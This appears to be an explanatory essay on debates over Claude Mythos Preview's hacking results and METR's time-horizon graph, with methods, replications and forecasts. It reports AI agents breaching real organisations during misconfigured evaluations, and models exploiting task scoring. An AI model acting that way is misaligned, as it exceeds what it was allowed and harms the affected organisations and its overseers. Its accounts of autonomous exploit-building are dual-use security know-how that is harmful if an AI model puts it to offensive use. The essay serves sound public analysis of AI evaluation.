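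The range of forecasts in the trial survey narrowed considerably in the second round. The Institute attributes this to forecasters seeing both the trial result and other people's forecasts. They received both at once, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. If people mostly moved towards the group's median, the narrowing reflects politeness or modesty more than laboratory evidence. Showing half the forecasters, chosen at random, only the trial result would have separated the two effects.

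Only the forecasts about future trials can be checked. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only five successes would fall in that range. Six would exceed three-quarters of the forecasts.

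## Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking tests

Experts disagreed sharply about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, although hacking tests should be easier to agree on than biology tests. A model can do the hacking itself on a computer, so the gap between a test and the real thing should be narrower than it is for growing a virus, where a chatbot can only advise and a person still has to do the laboratory work. Anthropic called the model a "watershed moment for security" and withheld it from the public. Within about two weeks, critics were doubting that it was much of an advance, and a security company had reproduced part of its work with small models, some of which anyone can download.

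### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

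Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet access and asked the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Claude first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with the most promising, and a final copy filtered out minor problems.

The best-known finding was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. It came from about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The model also found a flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and built an exploit that gave an attacker complete control of certain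 servers.

Mythos Preview's biggest improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship, was in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Outsiders could check only a small part of this. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. For some of the flaws, they published a cryptographic fingerprint of the write-up, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic has not changed it since April. They also had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. From this sample, Carlini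 and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted defenders to fix the most important software before other developers had similar models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if developers release them carelessly.

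### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", in which a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

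Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the results.

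| Model | Finished the 32-step attack | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

People who compared GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, with the first test of Mythos Preview saw a tie, while those who used the newer version saw Mythos Preview succeed twice as often, 6 times to 3. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the newer version is better than GPT-5.5. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

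ARY News also wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities within a month. But the rise from 3 to 6 mostly reflects which version AISI had. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version, and the stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April.

AISI noted that its simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and that the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems, once someone had given it access to the network. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

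Some readers mistook this uncertainty for a finding. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", which AISI had not tested. Some readers of OpenAI's 2024 biology study had made the same mistake. AISI's results also don't support the opposite claim by New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation would be able to hack any major infrastructure system.

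### AISLE's replication

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested how much of Anthropic's showcase needed a frontier model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, describes how the company isolated the code containing each flaw and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

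The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model reconstructed it fully and another partly. A third, Qwen3 32B, correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that no model is best at every security task and the advantage comes mainly from the system around the model, meaning the software and expertise used to choose what to examine and to check the results.

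Sceptics soon cited the experiment. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie used it to argue that it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were. Cal Newport, who writes about technology and attention, cites it twice without noticing in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* He first quotes the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that small models had recovered much of the same analysis, and then describes Fort's test as a further finding. As a reader pointed out in the comments, the quoted words come from Fort's post, so both findings rest on one experiment, which is weaker evidence than two independent experiments would have been.

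The main objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part for his models. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs for a flaw that might not exist, while Fort's models received the faulty function and often a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges that his results are therefore an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

A model could also have passed Fort's first test by calling everything vulnerable. After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions through several models three times each. Every model caught the flaw every time, but only one reliably recognised that the corrected code was safe, and three wrongly flagged it in all three runs. If a model gives the same answer for flawed and sound code, its warning has a likelihood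 ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence of a flaw.

### Searching a whole program

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each of two flaws and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None of them identified either flaw completely. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts. Given only the faulty function, it identified all three components of the flaw once and two of them in the other seven attempts. This supports the critics' view that much of the difficulty is in the search.

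Eight failed attempts can't show that a model is unable to find a bug. If Opus 4.6 had a 5% chance per attempt, it would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic used about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, though it spread them over many files. Semgrep also could not run Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how often it would have passed the same test.

How people divide up the work also seems to matter. The security company Vidoc explains in *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models* that it broke its reviews into smaller chunks when it used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to repeat Anthropic's work. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three.

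Fort replied by building a scanner that looks for flaws without being told which code contains them. *System Over Model* describes a short program that gives every file to a cheap model, then has the model re-examine its own reports and discard weak ones. Fort first tried it with six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All six found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and five never wrongly reported it in the corrected version.

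Fort then scanned the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. This scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests cost under $100 in total. Several of the reported bugs were real and previously unfixed, including one about 26 years old whose severity the FreeBSD team was still assessing. That is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without hints. But Fort does not claim that the scanner rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, the subtler of the two showcase findings.

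Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's own checks, and Fort's team closely reviewed only the top 30 or 40. A search of that size would be expected to produce many reports, since a false alarm on just 1% of 35,000 files would mean 350 false reports. A scanner like this is useful only if it also helps people discard the false reports.

A smaller independent test found the same problem. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* applied Fort's scanner to about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models. One run labeled 30 findings as valid, but the blogger read them all and found only one real defect, which was not the flaw Mythos Preview had found. The models usually noticed that flaw in repeated runs, so missing it was partly bad luck. Another filtering stage cut the 30 findings to five, and it kept that flaw when the blogger included it. Fort is right that a better system can compensate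 for a weaker model, but someone has to build that system, and a stronger model may need less of it.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

Much of this argument was about finding flaws, but Anthropic's announcement also claimed a large improvement in exploiting them. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated the two claims.

To compare how well models build exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better at building exploits.

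The clearest evidence comes from two newer and harder benchmarks, in which a model receives a known flaw and has to exploit it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report the results:

- ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code from web pages in Chrome and several other browsers. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of them. No other model did so on any of them with the same setup, although one managed two with its own proprietary tools.
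- ExploitGym has 898 flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw on 157 of them within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but academic researchers led the development of both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts of Anthropic's runs. Gary Marcus, who had also criticised OpenAI's 2024 biology study, collected reactions from security researchers who were unimpressed by Mythos Preview. According to Newport's summary, one of them pointed out that the Firefox exploits worked only with common protections switched off. ExploitBench kept the standard protections on, which answers this earlier criticism, but ExploitGym's main results also come from tests with the protections off.

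AISLE's experiments hardly bear on this claim. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave sensible answers, but he didn't have them build an exploit. When he described the main practical obstacle, none of them thought of the method Mythos Preview had used, though some suggested alternatives. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models. He argues, correctly, that defenders seldom need to build them, but that doesn't reassure someone worried about attackers.

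The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but people were also searching harder than before, because Anthropic was offering partners up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI was funding similar work. Perhaps Opus 4.6 would have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Testing Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same code with equal budgets would separate the two explanations.

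One of the partners, the browser maker Mozilla, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. But on curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it reported five problems, and only one was a real flaw, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had already scanned curl, so it could find only what they had missed. It also missed some flaws itself. AISLE reports that curl has since confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities, and expects to be able to claim credit for more than one of them.

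Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. These improvements partly depend on its skill at building exploits. When a model builds a working exploit, it proves that the flaw is real, so nobody needs to check. The small models' main weakness was that they produced hundreds of dubious reports, so a model that is good at exploiting flaws would help even someone who only wants to find and fix them.

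### Compatible conclusions

Many of the published conclusions can all be true, because their authors were addressing different questions.

| Who | Conclusion | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A leap in finding and exploiting flaws, so access should be limited | What would attackers gain if everyone had it? |
| AISI | Can attack weakly defended networks; unknown for defended ones | What can it do in a simulation? |
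| Fort | Cheap models can do much of the finding | Is it unique? |
| Schneier and Lie | No reason to think it unique; too little public evidence | Is it unique, and can outsiders check? |
| Newport | Solid incremental progress | Is it a break with the past, and should we believe the company? |
| Epoch AI | Well above trend on exploits, unclear on finding | Is it above trend? |

Marcus's round-up, as Newport describes it, is sceptical that Mythos Preview's abilities are unique. Semgrep took the opposite view in April, when one of its authors wrote in *Mythos* that the model was a significant advance, that existing models could not easily match it, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were right to restrict access.

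A model can be well above trend without being unique for long, because if it is seven months ahead, others should match it about seven months later. Cheng and colleagues themselves expected comparable models to be widely available within six to twelve months of May 2026. Schneier and Lie noted that OpenAI had already restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber by mid-April.

The dispute over whether the progress was incremental came partly from the choice of test. Newport pointed out that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, partly because some of its questions are too vague to answer properly, so the modest rise could hide a much larger improvement. Newport was right about the numbers he had, but better tests became available about a month later.

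Newport was also right that finding zero-days with AI was not new. Anthropic had already reported finding more than 500 with Opus 4.6. The new result was how reliably Mythos Preview turned flaws into working attacks, but sceptics paid less attention to this than to the number of bugs.

Later results have weakened the idea that Mythos is best at everything. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* counts eight security advisories that FreeBSD published in April 2026, three from Anthropic and three from AISLE. In August 2026, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested models on a type of website flaw that lets users reach other people's records. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws, while 14 of the other 16 configurations found more. Two models, one of them free to download, found more flaws than Mythos with fewer false alarms.

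Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that searches for many kinds of flaw at once, and it scored those results by a different method from the others. The surrounding software can greatly affect how many flaws a model finds. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found 6.5 times as many in its best setup as in its worst. Semgrep's result therefore does not establish that Mythos is a weak model, and it has no bearing on whether Mythos was unusually good at exploits. It does support Fort's view that no single ranking covers all security work.

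### Networks with defenders

AISI's results left open whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Later events provide some evidence, but not from controlled tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during a hacking evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches. Its models, including Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

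Successful attacks show that models can breach some live systems, so these abilities are not limited to simulations. But accounts of these attacks don't necessarily show how good the defences were or how many other attempts failed, so they don't measure how often models could breach well-defended systems.

*Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI went further in September and classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. If OpenAI applied that definition, it claimed for Astra what AISI couldn't establish about Mythos Preview. OpenAI has limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, so few outsiders can check the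 classification.

Even if these claims are correct, they don't determine how much damage attackers will do. TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* argues that most organisations are not breached through newly discovered flaws of this kind. It also says that attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner and sooner after they became public, that defenders were already failing to keep up, and that Mythos speeds up this trend. Defenders who take months to install updates may have more to fear from Mythos's ability to build exploits than from its ability to find zero-days, because attackers don't need to search for a flaw that has been published.

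### Trusting the company's account

Newport thinks people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently. On this view, an announcement is almost no evidence, because a company would describe its new model as a leap whether or not it was one. Others gave the announcement more weight because Anthropic was giving up revenue by declining to sell a product, which made the announcement less likely to be just advertising. Schneier and Lie, for example, took the decision as evidence that the company was serious.

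The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that weakens this argument. According to unnamed sources, Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If the company couldn't have sold the model widely anyway, it gave up little revenue by keeping it private, and the decision is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic could have been motivated by both safety and limited capacity.

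Anthropic's critics also had commercial interests. AISLE's business depends on the idea that a good system matters more than an exclusive model, and Semgrep sells scanning software that it combines with other companies' models. Clearbluejar's author teaches a paid course on the approach that his test supported. All of them published enough detail for others to check their work, so Brower could expose the false alarms in Fort's first experiment within days.

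Anthropic's announcement mixed claims that outsiders could check with claims they had to take on trust. Software maintainers confirmed and fixed the flaws it showcased, AISI confirmed a marked improvement at simulated attacks, and researchers outside the company verified the ExploitBench results. Outsiders could not check the thousands of unpublished vulnerabilities in the same way. The fingerprints could eventually prove that Anthropic held particular write-ups in April, but they cannot show how many of the other reports are real. Readers also cannot check the redacted evidence in METR's later report on research inside Anthropic.

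Schneier and Lie therefore objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. The 89% agreement on severity covers only reports that the model had already filtered, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised first. Semgrep's August test gives a partial answer. About 80% of the website flaws that Mythos reported were real, though the task differed from the one in April. Schneier and Lie asked for independent auditing, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil society.

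In October 2026, Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access. More people can therefore test its claims than in April, when about 50 organisations had the model, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

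## METR's time-horizon graph

When a benchmark such as CyberGym saturates, researchers need a harder one, and scores on the two aren't comparable. METR's time-horizon graph avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person takes to do them. It covers models released since 2019 and is one of the best-known charts about AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it as closely as AI researchers do.

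Forecasters extend the line on the graph to predict when AI will do work that takes people months. Some expect this in 2027. Others, such as Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, think the graph provides almost no evidence about when it will happen.

### From timed tasks to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has six steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.
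2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on expert estimates or on how long its own quality checks took.
3. It connects a model to software that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task.
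4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.
6. It plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth, and the slope gives the doubling time.

The curve has two adjustable numbers. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the chance of success is

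*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a *b* of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on about 90% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 2.4-hour tasks, 26% of 40-hour tasks and 9% of 167-hour tasks.

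A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A model's chance of success also varies from task to task at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

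### The series and how fast it doubles

The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which rounds METR's estimates. The last two come from METR's May notice about Mythos Preview and press reports of its November update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
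| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. METR then put the doubling time at 196 days for the full series, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Lee's rounded figures also show growth speeding up. The horizon took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, a doubling time of about six months, and 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours, a doubling time of a little over three months.

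In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are scarce. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and METR cited it as an example of how sensitive its results had become to analysis choices. A 20% cut matters little to anyone extending the trend, because if horizons double every four months, newer models make up the difference in about six weeks.

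A more serious problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. In February 2026, METR noted that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly insisted that the estimate was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

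### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities relevant to automating AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

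On tasks a computer can check, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This is close to what the earlier data implied. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time predicts 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra, and a seven-month doubling time predicts 24. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain and METR has since changed the tasks.

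The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

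One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check success, as it can for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. Epoch AI had already found that the recent speed-up in its own measures was mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other areas.

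The judgement results support different forecasts depending on how much of AI research is work a computer can check. If most of it is, a model with poor judgement could still greatly speed up research by doing that work. If progress is limited mostly by how well researchers choose what to try, longer horizons on checkable tasks would help much less. The results also can't be extended into a trend, because when staff reject every design, nobody can tell whether the models narrowly missed the standard or fell far below it.

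### One series, several dates

The number of months until the trend reaches a given task length is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(target ÷ starting horizon). From Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a working month (167 hours) and 7.4 to reach a working year (2,000 hours). The 80% rows in this table start from 2.4 hours, a fifth of 12.

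| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| Working year, 50% success | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Working month, 80% success | early 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| Working year, 80% success | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 |

The table therefore gives dates more than four years apart, all based on the same starting measurement. The choice of doubling time matters more for distant targets because the difference adds up with every doubling. It shifts the date for the working-month target by a year and the date for the working-year target by about two. Someone who thinks only the recent pace is relevant will choose a doubling time of four months or less, while someone who thinks the recent pace is a temporary burst will choose one closer to seven.

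Depending on where Opus 4.6's true horizon fell within its confidence interval, a four-month doubling time would put a horizon of one working month anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027. The early end is already ruled out, because the best public models measured in the November update had estimated horizons of about a week.

The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year around the end of 2027 instead of mid-2028, and becomes infinite in mid-2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2029. A 10% change per doubling would be nearly impossible to see in a handful of noisy points.

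METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also saw no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. The fit describes only past growth, however. In a list of the paper's limitations published by METR, one of its main authors says he thinks there is a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on task length. He adds that there is little data on when or how sharply this would happen.

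### Forecasters who build on the trend

Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. The group's forecasting model uses the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding, and includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The METR author points out that changing this number alone can move the model's date for the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

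Many forecasters extend the line more simply. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January data, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It treats this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near and gives a median estimate of three years. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use so much of their computing power for reinforcement learning that they can't keep increasing the share as quickly. Tenfold yearly growth means doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

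In 2025, others drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same graph. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the paper tells us little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading, because a seven-month doubling time is much too slow for a scenario like *AI 2027*.

Later results fell between the two forecasts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to six or seven hours by September 2026, but they reached about 40. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, recalls that the original *AI 2027* forecast had models by now doing tasks that take people months. The long-run trend's forecast was too low by a factor of about six, and the *AI 2027* forecast was too high by at least a factor of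 four on METR's scale.

### Are the tasks and the timings sound?

Witkin's first complaint is that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. The original paper listed differences between its tasks and real work. For example, a computer can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Real work has all of these difficulties, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would probably fail at many ordinary jobs that take 12 hours.

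His second complaint is that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, mostly its own peers. METR says most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their skill could bias the results in either direction. The METR author accepts that top engineers would be faster than the testers, which would shorten the horizons. METR also warns that its testers lack the background of someone who already knows a project, which probably also makes its times too long.

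An error in the human times affects the trend much less than it affects any one model's horizon. If every time is too long by the same factor, each point on the graph is too high by the same distance and the slope is unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by reanalysing the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a four-month doubling time, correcting horizons that were 2.3 times too long would delay a predicted date by only about five months.

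METR leaves out attempts in which the tester failed, on the grounds that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that counting these attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving them out therefore makes models look weaker, so it can't explain why the graph might be too alarming.

Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious, because they would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger testers may have received the harder tasks, but could not check this without more data from METR. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short and progress has been faster than the graph shows. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, not measured ones. If METR overestimated those times, some of the acceleration in 2025 was not real.

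In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise of measuring difficulty in human hours flawed. One task, writing code to match payments across time zones and currencies, took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Another task might take people just as long because it is tedious, but tedium doesn't affect a computer program.

Some evidence supports this objection. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rises nearly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are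 tenfold increases. OpenAI also found no relation between a model's success rate on paid software jobs and what the jobs paid, a result the METR author says he still cannot explain.

Fithian's result makes the graph a less reliable measure, but it doesn't obviously make recent progress less impressive. GPT-4 and o1 are roughly at the two ends of the easy stretch, and later models have crossed the harder stretch in less time than it took to get from GPT-4 to o1.

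A related objection is that the horizon may be little more than a test score in different units. All the models in a suite face much the same tasks, so whichever solves more of them gets the longer horizon. On a test with ten levels, each containing tasks twice as long as the level below, a model that cleared one more level would gain ten percentage points and double its horizon. Models whose scores rose by ten points a year would then show perfect exponential growth in their horizons. People who follow AI have found that they can roughly predict horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Naam, about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

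So the human times express the results in a unit that people understand, but they add little independent evidence that models are improving. The METR author describes the measure in much the same way, as a conversion of benchmark performance into an intuitive comparison with people. The objection matters most to those who treat a 167-hour horizon as significant in itself, since a different conversion would place that milestone at a different level of benchmark performance.

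### From the benchmark to real jobs

Naam offers the strongest evidence against using the graph to predict real work. He compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. At 80% success, he puts the real task length at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

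Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's researchers estimate how long a task would take someone who knows it well. Naam reports that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI. His benchmark figures are also predictions from an index, because METR had not measured the newest models on tasks of those lengths.

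The choice of success rate greatly changes the comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through these figures gives the following rough horizons.

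| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

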